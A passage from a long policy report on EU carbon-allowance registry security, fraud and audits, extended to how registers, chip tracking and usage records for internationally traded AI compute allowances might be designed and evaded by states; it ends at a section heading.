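Those authorities can see more than before. Europol has permanent read-only access to the registry's data. Police, tax offices, courts, financial supervisors and, since 2023, the European Public Prosecutor's Office can request data for investigations, prosecutions and market supervision. Administrators may choose to report every transfer above a certain size to the police and tax authorities. Such reports might have exposed the new companies that sold millions of allowances in 2009.

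The list of recipients now includes judicial authorities. In Holcim's case, the EU courts held that a Brussels judge hearing an urgent civil application did not count as a law enforcement authority. Today a judge could clearly ask for data in a criminal investigation, but it is less certain that a judge could do so just to help an owner sue, because the request must serve one of the listed purposes, which concern crime, tax and supervision. National law may allow further disclosure if it has a legitimate aim and is proportionate.

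Everyone else has to wait about three years. The list of transactions that the Commission published in October 2025 ends on 1 October 2022.

### What the rules cost traders and small firms

The delay itself costs little. At 2011 prices, 50,000 allowances were worth about €750,000, and two days' interest on that sum at 4% a year is about €160. A dealer that trades regularly with the same partners can avoid this cost by putting them on its trusted list.

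The seller can cancel a transfer to an unlisted account until two hours before it happens, so a dishonest seller could take the buyer's money and then cancel. Paying a stranger at once has therefore become riskier, and a sensible buyer will pay only after the allowances arrive. This delay in payment is a useful side effect, because the thieves and missing traders needed to sell to strangers and collect the money the same day.

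A carousel ring could adapt more easily. Its companies could put each other's accounts on their lists and, after an initial wait of four working days, complete a whole round of sales in one afternoon. The delays protect owners against thieves but barely hinder people trading allowances they own, so stopping the tax fraud still depends on the reverse charge.

The rules burden small firms more. A plant that makes one transfer a year still needs two authorised representatives, each of whom must provide identity papers, proof of address and a criminal record certificate. A notary or similar person must certify any copies no more than three months before the application, and the administrator may ask for translations. Approving a representative can take 40 working days if the administrator needs extra time. The Commission charges account holders nothing, but national administrators may charge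 a reasonable fee.

The rules ease some of the administrative burden. Administrators can retrieve information from official databases instead of asking for paper documents, and they can reuse the documents of someone who already represents another account. An airline with emissions below 25,000 tonnes a year may appoint someone else to open its account and surrender allowances for it. One person may represent several firms, so a small operator can hire a consultant as its second representative. But a consultant who serves fifty firms becomes a very attractive target for thieves.

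### The log after 2012

Before 2012, a transfer left a record in two national registries and in the central log, which were run by different organisations. After the move to a single registry, the European Commission ran both the registry and the log. In 2023 it made the log formally part of the Union Registry to remove duplicate computer systems. It said that this would not affect functionality or security, and that all the checks required by the directive would continue.

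The amendment mostly replaced the log's name with the registry's. As a result, one sentence now requires the Union Registry to run checks before it runs its checks, a sequence that made sense when separate systems performed the two stages. The periodic reconciliation used to compare each registry's holdings with the log's copy. It now compares the Union Registry's account balances with its own list of completed transactions.

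A separate log had been little use against stolen passwords, but it could expose an intruder who altered a registry's database directly. Such an intruder could bypass the second representative, the trusted list and the delay, because the registry's own software enforces all three. A copy controlled by another organisation would still show the original balances. The regulation requires systems to safeguard and recover the data, and the Commission may well keep protected backups that serve this purpose. But no outside body has to keep a second record and compare it with the registry's.

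### One system for every account

A serious break-in would also affect more accounts than before. The intruders in Prague took allowances from five accounts in one country, but the same access to the Union Registry could expose every account in the system. The separate national registries had not contained the damage either, since the Commission had to stop transfers in all of them in January 2011. One well-defended system is probably still safer than about thirty, several of which had ignored cheap improvements for a year.

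The Commission closed the registry completely on 1 July 2013 so that it could delete the allowances left over from 2008 to 2012 and create an equal number for the new trading period. It reopened the registry on 8 July. The Commission had planned the closure, and no surrender deadline fell in that week.

The Commission's guide for users mentions no theft after those of 2010 and 2011. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because the guide is not a record of incidents. Account holders must report suspected fraud to the police, who either forward the report to the national administrator or leave the account holder to do so. Registry data are also confidential. A small theft might therefore never become public, though one as large as Holcim's would be hard to hide.

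An unplanned registry outage would do the most harm in the last days of September, when operators are completing their surrenders and face a penalty of €100 or more for each tonne they fail to cover. National administrators can act for a firm that cannot log in, but they use the same registry, so they could not help if the whole system were down. The Commission must therefore keep backup hardware and software ready and make the registry available day and night.

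## Audit and market supervision since 2012

The Union Registry's controls do little against people who launder money or evade tax through their own accounts, or who report false emissions. Catching them requires staff to check applicants, monitor trades and inspect plants, and auditors found in 2015 that much of this work was weak.

### The audit of 2015

On 2 July 2015 the European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's institutions, published Special Report 6/2015 on the trading system. It covered the market's protection against abuse and how the Commission and member states ran the system from 2008 to 2012. According to the Court's press release, *EU Emissions Trading System* (2015), the auditors gathered evidence in Germany, France, Italy, Poland, the United Kingdom, Greece and Spain, chosen by the volume and type of their emissions. The selection left out Denmark, whose registry was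 notoriously lax, and Romania and the Czech Republic, where the two largest thefts took place.

The European Court of Auditors' *Integrita a uplatňovanie systému EU ETS* (2015), the Slovak edition of the full report, describes the Union Registry as high-risk because of the money at stake and the wide range of account holders. The auditors accepted that security had improved considerably and that reported incidents had become much rarer. But they found significant weaknesses in how member states checked new accounts, monitored transactions and worked with regulators.

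The rules on new accounts were already fairly strict. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 389/2013* required national administrators to verify an applicant's documents and let them refuse anyone whose documents were incomplete or false. The problem therefore probably lay more in how states applied the rules than in the rules themselves. The auditors asked the Commission to promote good practice and the states to make sure the checks took place.

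No one adequately monitored trades across borders, because national administrators dealt only with their own countries' accounts and data protection rules restricted the Commission's monitoring of transactions. If a group of companies traded allowances through accounts in five countries, each administrator might see only an ordinary purchase and sale. The auditors asked the Commission to consider how the EU could monitor such trades centrally. They also found that no EU body supervised the emissions market and that national regulators and the Commission did not cooperate enough.

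Another concern was the legal status of allowances, which matters to lenders. A cement maker might want to borrow against its allowances, but a bank will lend on good terms only if it is sure that, if the firm goes bankrupt, it will get the allowances ahead of anyone else to whom the firm has pledged them. Szabo reported that the auditors wanted the Commission to examine whether to treat allowances as property and, if firms could pledge them, to set up a way to register lenders' claims.

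### A cautious response

According to the auditors' press release, the Commission accepted the recommendations, but Szabo reported that it accepted most of them. The Commission committed only to analysing the benefits of clarifying the legal status of allowances, considering whether and how to provide for lenders' claims, and monitoring the member states more rigorously.

The Council of the European Union, which represents member governments, was also in no hurry. Its *Special Report No 06/2015 from the European Court of Auditors* (2015), conclusions adopted that October, noted that many recent improvements already addressed the auditors' concerns. The Council postponed the remaining questions, including exemptions from financial rules and the monitoring of transactions, until the EU had seen how its new financial market rules worked. Those rules were due in January 2017 but started a year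 late.

Some of the gaps have since narrowed. A 2023 amendment to the trading directive requires the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to monitor the carbon market and report on it regularly, although national supervisors still act against individual firms. The legal status of allowances has changed less. *KI zur Verwaltungsautomatisierung und zur Erkennung krimineller Aktivitäten im Emissionshandel* (Winger, Cludius and colleagues, 2026), a study for Germany's Federal Environment Agency, finds that member states still classify allowances differently.

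### Allowances become financial instruments

Before 2018, EU financial law covered futures on allowances but generally not spot trades, which the carousel rings had used. In January 2018 a revised law known as MiFID II classified the allowances themselves as financial instruments. This brought them under rules on market abuse and money laundering, according to *Nature Credits*, an October 2026 commentary by Albertus Geldenhuys for the Royal United Services Institute, a British security think tank.

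A firm that trades allowances for clients, or as a business of its own, now generally needs a licence and comes under a national financial supervisor. A licensed firm must also identify its customers and their owners, watch for unusual transactions and report suspicions to the financial intelligence unit.

The ban on market abuse applies to everyone, licensed or not, and covers price manipulation and trading on inside information. For example, a power company that has decided to close a large coal plant knows that demand for allowances will fall, so it may not sell its spare allowances before the news is public. Emitters must publish such information themselves unless their plants emit no more than six million tonnes a year and stay below a limit on combustion capacity.

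Many traders don't need a licence. An operator that has to surrender allowances may trade them on its own account without one, as long as it does not serve clients or use high-frequency trading techniques. Other companies may do so if trading is only a sideline to their main business. Anti-money-laundering law generally doesn't require these firms to find out who they are trading with. In 2015 the auditors listed operators trading for themselves, small traders and private spot deals as areas where supervision was unsettled.

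The new rules would have made little difference to the banks in the carousel cases, because they already had duties against money laundering in 2009. BlueNext and the Caisse des Dépôts reported their suspicions but kept completing the trades. The rules would have mattered more for intermediaries without a financial licence. But Winnington, the technology distributor that bought Armstrong's stolen allowances, might still have escaped them by arguing that trading allowances was only a sideline.

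### Three gaps and three losses

Geldenhuys argues that the EU closed each of three gaps only after a loss. It changed the VAT rules after the carousel fraud, improved registry security after the thefts, and brought allowances under financial law only in 2018. Geldenhuys warns that the EU may repeat this with nature credits, a planned market in which landholders would earn money for restoring habitats or species. The Commission's 11-page roadmap for that market, published in July 2025, does not mention fraud, money laundering or crime. Worldwide sales of biodiversity credits totalled only $6.99 million from early 2022 to August 2026, so this would be a good time to decide who has to check the customers, while the market is still small.

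The pattern fits the carbon market fairly well, but not perfectly. The EU chose a single registry in April 2009, before the first theft, and the central log began rejecting credits surrendered a second time three months before Hungary sold its used credits. Neither measure prevented the losses. The commentary also does not tie the third gap to a particular loss. The carousel fraud is the obvious candidate, since no outside regulator received reports of BlueNext's spot trades. If so, financial law took more than eight years to close the gap.

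### Who can see the trades

The European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO) can now obtain registry data, as can Europol and national authorities. Since 2021 it has prosecuted crimes against the EU's finances in participating member states, including cross-border VAT fraud that causes at least €10 million of damage. Had it existed at the time of the carousel frauds, it could have treated a large carousel as one case instead of leaving each country to pursue its own part.

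The public can see accounts, their holders and completed transfers, but not prices or payments, and transfers appear only after about three years. With that delay, trades from the peak of the carousel fraud in May 2009 would have become public in 2012, long after the rings had moved on. Economists have used the published records to show how seldom many factories trade, but the records are too old to warn anyone of a crime in progress. Winger and colleagues stopped at 2020 because the October 2024 release they used had incomplete figures for 2021. When their study appeared in April 2026, its newest trades were more than five years old.

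### Machine learning on applications and emission records

The Federal Environment Agency commissioned this study to find out whether machine learning could save its staff time and help them detect crime. The first test used 1,694 applications to open a German account. The agency's DEHSt unit had approved 1,359 of them and refused 335. The second test used 42,296 records of fuel use at 847 energy plants between 2005 and 2022. DEHSt's checks had led to a corrected emissions figure in 186 of them.

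The researchers trained three kinds of model to reproduce DEHSt's decisions. A support vector machine weights each entry in a form and adds up the results. A decision tree sorts cases through a sequence of simple tests. A neural network combines the entries in several layers, so it can learn more complicated patterns, but people can hardly tell why it reached a result.

| Model | Refused applications recognised (of 335) | Approved applications wrongly flagged (of 1,359) | Faulty records recognised (of 186) | Sound records wrongly flagged (of 42,110) |
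|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 136 | 14 | 169 | 5,556 |
| Decision tree | 263 | 9 | 152 | 7,107 |
| Neural network | 244 | 34 | 181 | 2,272 |

The researchers tested the models for account applications on the same applications they had trained them on, so the respectable results may not carry over to new ones. With only 335 refusals and 45 items of information about each application, a model can easily overfit, meaning that it fits chance patterns in the data. The researchers suspected that overfitting explained the decision tree's higher score and preferred the neural network. Even on the applications it was trained on, the network missed 91 of the 335 refusals. The study's text gives the network a success rate above 90% for both approvals and refusals, but the study's table gives 72.8% for refusals.

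The models also lacked most of the information a human checker uses. DEHSt staff compare an application with identity documents, the commercial register and the company's website. For names and addresses, the models' data recorded only whether the applicant had filled in the box. The data often did not show why DEHSt had refused an application, so a forged passport and a missing form might look the same. In the support vector machine, the account holder's country of birth counted most towards refusal. The researchers could see no clear connection between such entries and the real grounds for a decision, and an authority could hardly defend a refusal based on birthplace.

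The main difficulty with the emission records was that errors were rare. The neural network recognised 181 of the 186 faulty records but flagged 2,453 in all, so only about one in 14 flagged records was actually faulty. It classified 94.6% of all records correctly, but declaring every record sound would have been right 99.6% of the time. The network was also the best of 1,248 model variants, which makes it more likely that some of its success was luck.

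Winger and colleagues concluded that checking all these alarms by hand would create considerable extra work. Although the alarms average only about 136 a year over 18 years, the network's output doesn't show why a record was flagged, so a checker would not know what to look for. The network might also perform much worse on new records. The researchers thought the results could at most help improve DEHSt's existing automatic checks, which flag problems such as implausible year-to-year changes.

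More data would reduce the overfitting, but the models would still learn only from errors that DEHSt had found. If a false report had got past its staff, it would have counted as correct in the training data.

### The search for laundering patterns

The third test was for money laundering. A criminal could buy allowances with illegal money, pass them through several accounts to hide where the money came from, and then sell them and invest the proceeds. The purchase is the easiest stage to detect, but the registry does not record payments, so the researchers concentrated on the transfers between accounts.

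They started with about 850,000 transactions from 2011 to 2020, left out transfers within the same corporate group and added up what each remaining holder did on each day. This gave 462,362 daily observations. They had no confirmed or suspected laundering cases to train a model on, so they used an isolation forest, a method that looks for anything unusual:

1. The program picks a characteristic at random, such as the volume sold, and divides the observations at a random value.
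2. It keeps dividing the groups in this way. A holder that sold a huge volume on a Sunday ends up alone after a few divisions, while a typical one stays in a group for much longer.
3. It repeats the whole process many times and flags the observations that, on average, were alone soonest.

The researchers set the share to flag at 5%, or about 23,000 observations, so that number does not measure how much laundering there was. Only the distribution of the flagged observations is informative, and much of it has innocent explanations. The rate was highest in 2016, at 12.2%, when the Brexit referendum shifted trade between European exchanges. It was 24.8% for airlines, compared with 4.3% for other accounts. Airlines had joined the system only in 2012, and in the same year the EU stopped requiring allowances for flights to and from other continents. Venezuela had the highest rate of any country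 over the decade but no flagged observations from 2014 onwards, perhaps because its airlines no longer had to take part.

June and July also stood out, and the researchers suggested that criminals might expect less supervision during the holidays. But the mix of traders is also different in those months because the rush before the April surrender deadline is over. When the researchers changed the period or the variables, the pattern of flagged observations changed considerably. They concluded that, without manual checks, the method could not show which trades carried a risk of laundering.

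The researchers left out the years before 2011 to keep VAT fraud out of the data, but those years contain the best-documented criminal trades in the market's history. Testing the method on them would have made the results easier to judge by showing whether it picks out carousel traders, though launderers may behave differently.

Estimates of how much money laundering takes place are based on surveys. In *Detecting money laundering in emissions trading*, Bussmann (2020) used interviews and questionnaires to estimate that at least 300 cases per trading year in the German part of the registry give grounds for suspicion. Most of these cases would not show up in the registry's present data, so Bussmann recommended that it also record prices, payment routes and each account holder's line of business. *EU ETS*, Umweltbundesamt's later survey of account holders across the EU, made similar recommendations,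 including a limit on cash payments.

More data would not eliminate false alarms. In interviews for a thesis that was part of the German project, experts from financial firms said that their own systems raised many. According to the thesis, too many alarms can overwhelm the people who check them, so launderers benefit from causing them. Financial firms also use these systems to examine the transactions of people whom the authorities or the press have already linked to crime.

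### False emission reports

The registry also depends on emissions figures that each plant reports from outside it. Suppose a coal plant emits five million tonnes of carbon dioxide in a year but reports four million. It surrenders four million allowances, and the registry shows that it has met its obligation. At €70 per allowance, the plant has saved €70 million. Every transfer is genuine, so an auditor could check the whole registry without finding anything wrong.

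Unlike theft, a false report also means that some emissions are not counted against the cap, a million tonnes in this example. A stolen allowance still covers only one tonne, no matter who surrenders it, so total emissions stay within the cap.

At the end of 2025, the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a consortium of investigative journalists, published findings of this kind about Complexul Energetic Oltenia, a state-owned Romanian power company. According to an AFP article carried by Imaz Press, the company had declared emissions far below the average for its coal-fired plants, saving it hundreds of millions of euros in allowances. A low figure alone does not prove intent, because the carbon content of coal varies. The article also describes a Bulgarian case in which the EPPO carried out searches in February 2023 over possible false emission reports. That investigation was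 still open when the article appeared.

The main safeguard is a private verifier, which the operator hires to check its report. In 2023, 104 accredited firms covered about 8,600 sites, an average of roughly 83 each, and issued nine negative opinions. The Dutch consultancy SQ Consult judged reporting quality to be fairly high, but negative opinions would also be rare if verifiers were missing false reports.

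Public authorities are supposed to check the verifiers. The 2015 audit found that from 2008 to 2012 the authorities had not done so properly and had made few visits to plants. The EU has since tightened the rules, but staff remain scarce. France has about 1,000 sites but only two or three inspectors per region to handle these reports, and all of them have other duties.

Bureau Veritas, which verifies about a third of the French sites, told AFP that its checks can go as far as reading the gas meter and looking at delivery notes for fuel oil. Such checks can expose a false report because they compare the operator's figure with a physical measurement or a supplier's records.

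## What a register of compute allowances would record

No state has issued compute allowances, and no market in them exists. The proposals that come closest differ on what an allowance would permit. One would limit how much computing hardware a country may have, while another would limit the power that companies use to run AI models. A ledger of allowances like the Union Registry could not enforce either limit by itself, because it would not show what chips a holder has or how they are being used.

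Compute allowances would differ from the computing capacity that firms already buy and sell. A company that rents a thousand chips for a week buys the use of real machines, and no law limits how many machines there are. An allowance would have value only because a government forbade its holder to have or use more compute without it. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* reports that the US government has not created the spot or forward market in computing capacity that its 2025 plan proposed. In August 2026 the chip maker Nvidia and six financial institutions announced preliminary agreements on platforms for financing such capacity. Neither the proposed market nor the financing platforms involve a cap on compute.

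### Permits in Plan A

*AI 2040* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, published in July 2026 under the name "Plan A". In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, AI that is smarter than humans in every way. They delay it until 2040. The group calls the scenario a recommendation and not a prediction.

In the scenario, the participating countries agree that their total production of computing hardware and robots may grow at most fourfold a year. By 2032 the United States has a cap of 80 million robots and 5 billion "H100-equivalents", each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Firms want far more than the cap allows, so permits become expensive, and a permit for one robot costs around $200,000.

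Summaries of the plan give other figures. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with one of its authors, put the limit at one doubling a year. After three years, fourfold annual growth would allow 64 times the original level, while annual doubling would allow eight times, so a ledger based on the wrong figure would be off by a factor of eight.

According to Antoine Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, governments auction the permits and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) also list state-issued compute permits among the ways to share wealth once AI does most work. They expect more lasting results from spreading capital ownership or from a basic income funded by taxes on capital.

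The permits would be worth much less if demand turned out lower than the scenario assumes. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* reports that critics dispute the scenario's assumptions about the returns from automated research and how fast new technology spreads. If firms wanted to add fewer chips than the cap allowed, a permit would cost almost nothing and the dividend would shrink.

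### Allowances for running models

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) instead proposes allowances to make companies use computation more efficiently, which would cut emissions and give smaller firms something to sell. Each large AI company would receive free "AI Allowances" for a quantity of power, for example ten allowances of one megawatt each. The allowances would cover only inference (running a finished model to answer users), not training. Companies could sell spare allowances or save them for later years, and would pay a heavy penalty for using more than they held.

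A company receives *A = O × B × C* allowances, where *O* is the computation it performs, *B* is a benchmark for the power needed per operation, and *C* is an adjustment that is normally 1. A company that needs only 80% of the benchmark power can do the same work with 80% of its allowances and sell the rest, or use them all to do 25% more work.

Bornstein and Bedi also prove that their system reduces computation, using a simple model of a company's choices. The company performs *x* operations. Its model's errors shrink as 1/*x*<sup>*k*</sup>, and each operation costs *a*. Without trading, its best choice is

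*x* = (*k*/*a*)<sup>1/(*k*+1)</sup>.

If it can also buy or sell the right to an operation at a price *b*, the best choice becomes

*x* = (*k*/(*a*+*b*))<sup>1/(*k*+1)</sup>.

This is always smaller, because every operation the company performs now also uses up an allowance it could have sold. With *k* = 1 and both *a* and *b* at 0.01, computation falls from 10 units to about 7.1.

In the proof, the price is given, but in practice it depends on how scarce allowances are. The allocation formula gives more allowances to a company that performs more computation, so allowances are less scarce than the word "cap" suggests. The EU fixed the total first and then divided it among installations. To guarantee a limit on the total, Bornstein and Bedi's governing body would have to do something similar, such as scaling down every company's share.

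### Allowances, chips and computation

These proposals would need up to three separate records, which are easy to confuse because all of them might be called a compute register.

| Record | What it shows | EU carbon market counterpart | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance ledger | Who holds allowances, and every transfer | Union Registry | Whether the holder has more chips than allowances |
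| Chip register | Where each chip is and who owns it | List of permitted installations | What the chip is doing, or that an unregistered chip exists |
| Usage record | How much computation the chips perform and for what purpose | Verified emission reports | What happens on chips outside the record |

The chip register would be much harder to keep than its EU counterpart. A cement works stays where it is, and regulators know about it before it opens. Chips worth millions of euros fit in a lorry, and their owner can resell them or move them abroad within days.

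### Tracking the chips

Proposals from 2025 would have states register AI chips, record everyone who has held them and give 14 days' notice of transfers. Plan A has similar rules. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip makers, large buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell chips.

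New chips would be easier to record, because few factories can make them and inspectors can count them as they leave. For chips already sold, investigators would have to work through old sales records. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that they could trace 98.5% of them. The register would then start with about 15,000 chips missing for every million in existence. That might be tolerable if the missing chips were scattered among many owners, but much less so if one government had them all.

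Checks on where chips are located could help keep the register up to date. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia will require them from specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States, though it has not said when. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimates that the checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. This is usually enough to identify the country but not the building. However, the data centres of Johor in Malaysia are within 20 miles of Singapore, so the checks might not show which of the two countries a chip is in.

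A register also needs a rule about which chips belong in it. Plan A leaves out consumer hardware, on the view that no government could secretly gather enough of it to matter. Astral Codex Ten notes that this might change if production of consumer hardware roughly doubled. The countries might then have to cap those chips too, or have makers redesign them to be useless for training AI.

### Recording what the chips do

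The simplest usage record is a log that a data centre's operator keeps and sends to a regulator. Research on verification in 2025 found that operators could probably falsify such a log by leaving out a job or mislabelling it, for example by entering a training run as work for customers. Bornstein and Bedi's scheme would be especially exposed to mislabelling because it requires no allowances for training. A company could save money by labelling inference as training, much as a coal plant saves money by under-reporting its emissions. An electricity meter would not reveal the false label, because the same chips can run inference for customers by day and train a new model at night, and the meter measures only the total.

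Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute and that an independent auditor verify the figures. In their example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. It would then move most of that research compute to serving customers and to safety work. They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI progress driven by AI itself, by about a year. Counting chips would not help enforce this cap, because a company could use the same chips whether it complied or cheated.

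An auditor would need evidence that the company could not simply write itself. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VII*, from a draft treaty against the development of superintelligence, lists possible methods:

- Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras watch the site.
- Instruments measure its power, heat and network traffic.
- Mechanisms built into the chips, or added later, report on their activity.
- The operator declares its jobs, and an international agency reruns some of them at its own facility to see whether the declarations are true.

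Rerunning a job is a strong test of what the operator declared, but it cannot reveal a job that the operator left out. The other measurements have to account for all the chips' working time. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a way to show how a cluster of chips was used, with evidence that the operator cannot tamper with. The method does not cover undeclared chips.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for checking computation between rival states, has the same gap. Its author replied to a critic that tracking the chips is a very important problem, but more political than technical. A usage record would therefore miss computation on any chip missing from the chip register. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) treats control of chip movements and changes to chip design as approaches governments could combine, and a market in allowances would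 probably need both.

### A sale that balances

Suppose one allowance lets a state have one chip. State A holds 1,000,000 allowances and has 900,000 chips. State B has 500,000 of each. State A sells 200,000 allowances to State B, which then installs 200,000 more chips.

| | Before the sale | After the sale | After B installs its chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's allowances | 1,000,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
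| A's chips | 900,000 | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| B's allowances | 500,000 | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| B's chips | 500,000 | 500,000 | 700,000 |
| All allowances | 1,500,000 | 1,500,000 | 1,500,000 |
| All chips | 1,400,000 | 1,400,000 | 1,600,000 |

The ledger balances throughout, because State A owned the allowances it sold and the total number of allowances never changes. But after the sale, State A has 100,000 more chips than allowances. When State B installs its new chips, the two states together exceed the cap by 100,000 chips, even though State B has an allowance for each of its own.

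Comparing the ledger with the chip register would expose the excess if the register were accurate. But a state that meant to cheat would have registered only 800,000 chips, so the two records would match. Only a physical count or a check on usage could reveal the unregistered chips. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling. An inspector would almost certainly notice that load at a declared site, but State A might spread the chips over twenty undeclared sites drawing 3.5 megawatts each.

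An honest seller could also end up over its limit. State A might plan to export 100,000 chips as soon as the sale goes through. The ledger can move allowances in minutes, but the chips would have to stay where they were for at least the 14-day notice period. It would be safer to require the chips to leave before the sale goes through.

The EU avoids this difficulty by comparing emissions with allowances once a year, which works because its limit applies to a year's total. A limit on how many chips a state may have at any one time has to be met continuously. Otherwise, State A could sell its allowances in January, run all its chips until December and buy the allowances back the day before the count.

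### What one allowance permits

The result of this example depends on what an allowance permits. If each one instead permitted a year's use of one chip, State A could keep all 900,000 chips and still comply with 800,000 allowances by running them at an average of about 89% of full use. Inspectors could not then check compliance by counting chips and would need the usage record.

| One allowance permits | When the holder can use it again | Record needed to enforce it |
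|---|---|---|
| Having one chip | When the chip is destroyed or leaves | Chip register |
| Having a set capacity, such as one H100-equivalent | When that capacity is destroyed or leaves | Chip register and an agreed rating for every model |
| Using a set amount of computation or energy | Never | Usage record |

Counting chips is simplest, but a cap on their number allows more computing power as chips improve. A state that replaced all its chips with ones three times as fast would triple its computing power without buying any more allowances.

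Counting capacity avoids this but requires agreement on how to rate a chip. Bornstein and Bedi give the H100 a maximum of 133.8 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. That figure leaves out the chip's tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Nvidia's rating with tensor cores is about 989 trillion at the same precision, more than seven times as high. An H100-equivalent could mean very different amounts of hardware, depending on which rating the rules used for other chips.

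A limit on use needs a period as well as a quantity. A megawatt is a rate of energy use, so an allowance of one megawatt could cap a data centre's power at every moment, or it could cap its energy over a year at 8,760 megawatt-hours. A company that ran at two megawatts for six months and then shut down for the rest of the year would break the cap on power but comply with the cap on energy.

The rules must also settle whether unused allowances expire. Bornstein and Bedi let companies save them, which makes sense if the aim is to limit emissions over many years. Saving would be dangerous in an agreement to slow AI down. A state that received a million allowances a year and used 80% of them would save a million in five years, enough to double its permitted computation in the sixth.

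The EU's rule of yearly surrender and cancellation could work for allowances that cover computation, but not for allowances that cover chips, because a chip is still there the next year. The ledger could tie each chip allowance to the chip's serial number and block the allowance's sale until the chip register shows that the chip is gone. Under this rule, State A in the example could have sold only its 100,000 spare allowances. The rule would require proof of destruction, since a state could otherwise report chips as scrapped, sell their allowances and keep using the chips.

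### One unit in two systems

Several countries or blocs might set up their own compute allowance systems and accept each other's allowances. Carbon markets already do this. Mondaq's *California's Cap-and-Invest Overhaul and the Expansion of North America's Largest Carbon Market* describes an agreement of 25 June 2026 under which California, Québec and Washington State will each accept allowances issued by the other two. The agreement requires further legal steps, and the joint market may not start until late 2027 or early 2028.

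Suppose two compute markets made such an agreement but kept separate ledgers. A company hands in 100,000 allowances in the first system to cover a year's computation there. If the second system has no record of this, the company can hand in the same allowances again to cover another 100,000 units of computation. Each ledger would balance, but 100,000 allowances would have covered 200,000 units. A similar gap let Hungary's used carbon credits back onto the market in 2010. The same remedy would work here, with both systems blocking an allowance as soon as either counted it. California and Québec make that easier by keeping their allowances in a shared tracking system.

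For chip allowances, the same check would have to cover the chips, because two systems may have different rules for which chips count towards their limits. Suppose State A counts every chip on its territory, while State B counts every chip its companies own anywhere. A chip in State A owned by a State B company would need an allowance in both systems, while a chip in State B owned by a State A company would need none. State A companies would then have a good reason to build their data centres in State B. If a chip is rented, the customer who decides what it computes may be in yet another country. Before accepting each other's allowances, the states would have to agree whether a chip counts towards the limit of its owner's country, its host country or its user's country.

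## Securing and auditing transfers of compute allowances between states

A treaty that let states trade compute allowances would have to settle who opens accounts, who approves transfers and who bears the loss after a theft. The EU settled these questions for carbon among member states that shared a court and had little reason to falsify their own registries, whereas states trading compute allowances might be military rivals. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that well-resourced governments would be the ones trying to defeat the checks on an AI agreement. Research on verifying such agreements covers chips and training runs much more than transfers of allowances, so most of the rules suggested here are inferences from the carbon cases.

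### Opening accounts

The carbon cases showed that one administrator with lax checks can let criminals into the whole market. The same would be true of compute, but the checks would be easier because there would be far fewer allowance holders. A treaty could name them all, perhaps one ministry in each country and a few dozen large companies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) already proposes identity checks on buyers of computing power, and an allowance registry could use the results.

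Demanding such information at the start is easier than collecting it later. In 2026 the EU's financial markets authority, ESMA, was still concerned that few Union Registry accounts carried legal entity identifiers, the standard codes for parties to financial trades. ESMA wants to make them mandatory for trading accounts, according to Cyprus Mail's *Financial firms drive majority of EU carbon market activity in 2025* (2026).

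An identifier would not expose a front company that a state had set up for itself, and the other parties could not rely on that state to say whether the company's documents were genuine. They should therefore be able to object before an account opens, which is feasible with fifty applicants but not with thousands.

The number of allowance holders might grow large if states extended cap-and-trade to consumer chips, which Astral Codex Ten describes as a possible later step in Plan A. The treaty could keep the number small by requiring chip makers, rather than millions of chip owners, to hold those allowances.

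### Approval and delay

In the carbon thefts, a thief with one stolen password could empty an account before anybody noticed. Requiring a second approver and a delay for each transfer would protect compute holders at least as well as carbon holders, and compute holders could accept a longer delay. The EU's registries recorded roughly 340 transactions per working day between 2011 and 2020. If a compute market had 200 transfers a year, registry staff could telephone both governments about every one.

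If an allowance costs $3,000, a sale of 100,000 is worth $300 million, and waiting 14 days at 4% annual interest costs about $460,000, or 0.15% of the price. The buyer might not lose any time, because the wait could run at the same time as the 14 days' notice proposed for moving chips. The EU lets transfers to trusted accounts go through at once, but states would have little reason to copy this exception in a compute treaty.

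Requiring a second approver protects a state from thieves but does little to stop the state itself from breaking the treaty. If a government orders a transfer that violates the treaty, both of its officials will approve it. Stopping such a transfer takes an outside check, for instance by inspectors who compare the seller's remaining allowances with its chips.

### Freezes and final transfers

Holcim's case showed that a registry operator needs an option between closing the whole system and doing nothing. A compute registry would also need the power to freeze particular allowances, but governments could abuse it by reporting a theft just to stop a rival from installing chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a governing council that starts with the United States and China as its only members.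 If such a council had to approve every freeze, either country could probably block any freeze that hurt it.

A short automatic freeze would avoid that problem. A holder that reported a theft could freeze the allowances for 14 days while an independent panel examined the order. If the report proved false, the holder would pay the buyer's costs.

A transfer also has to become final at some point, because carbon traders stopped buying when they feared that earlier owners might reclaim their allowances. The EU protects good-faith buyers but lets national law define good faith. This would work badly between rival states, whose courts might be reluctant to rule against their own governments. A fixed deadline would be simpler. Either side could contest a transfer during the 14-day wait, after which the victim could claim only compensation. The buyer would install no chips until the wait was over,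 so a cancelled transfer would not leave it with chips it had no right to run.

### Who sees the data

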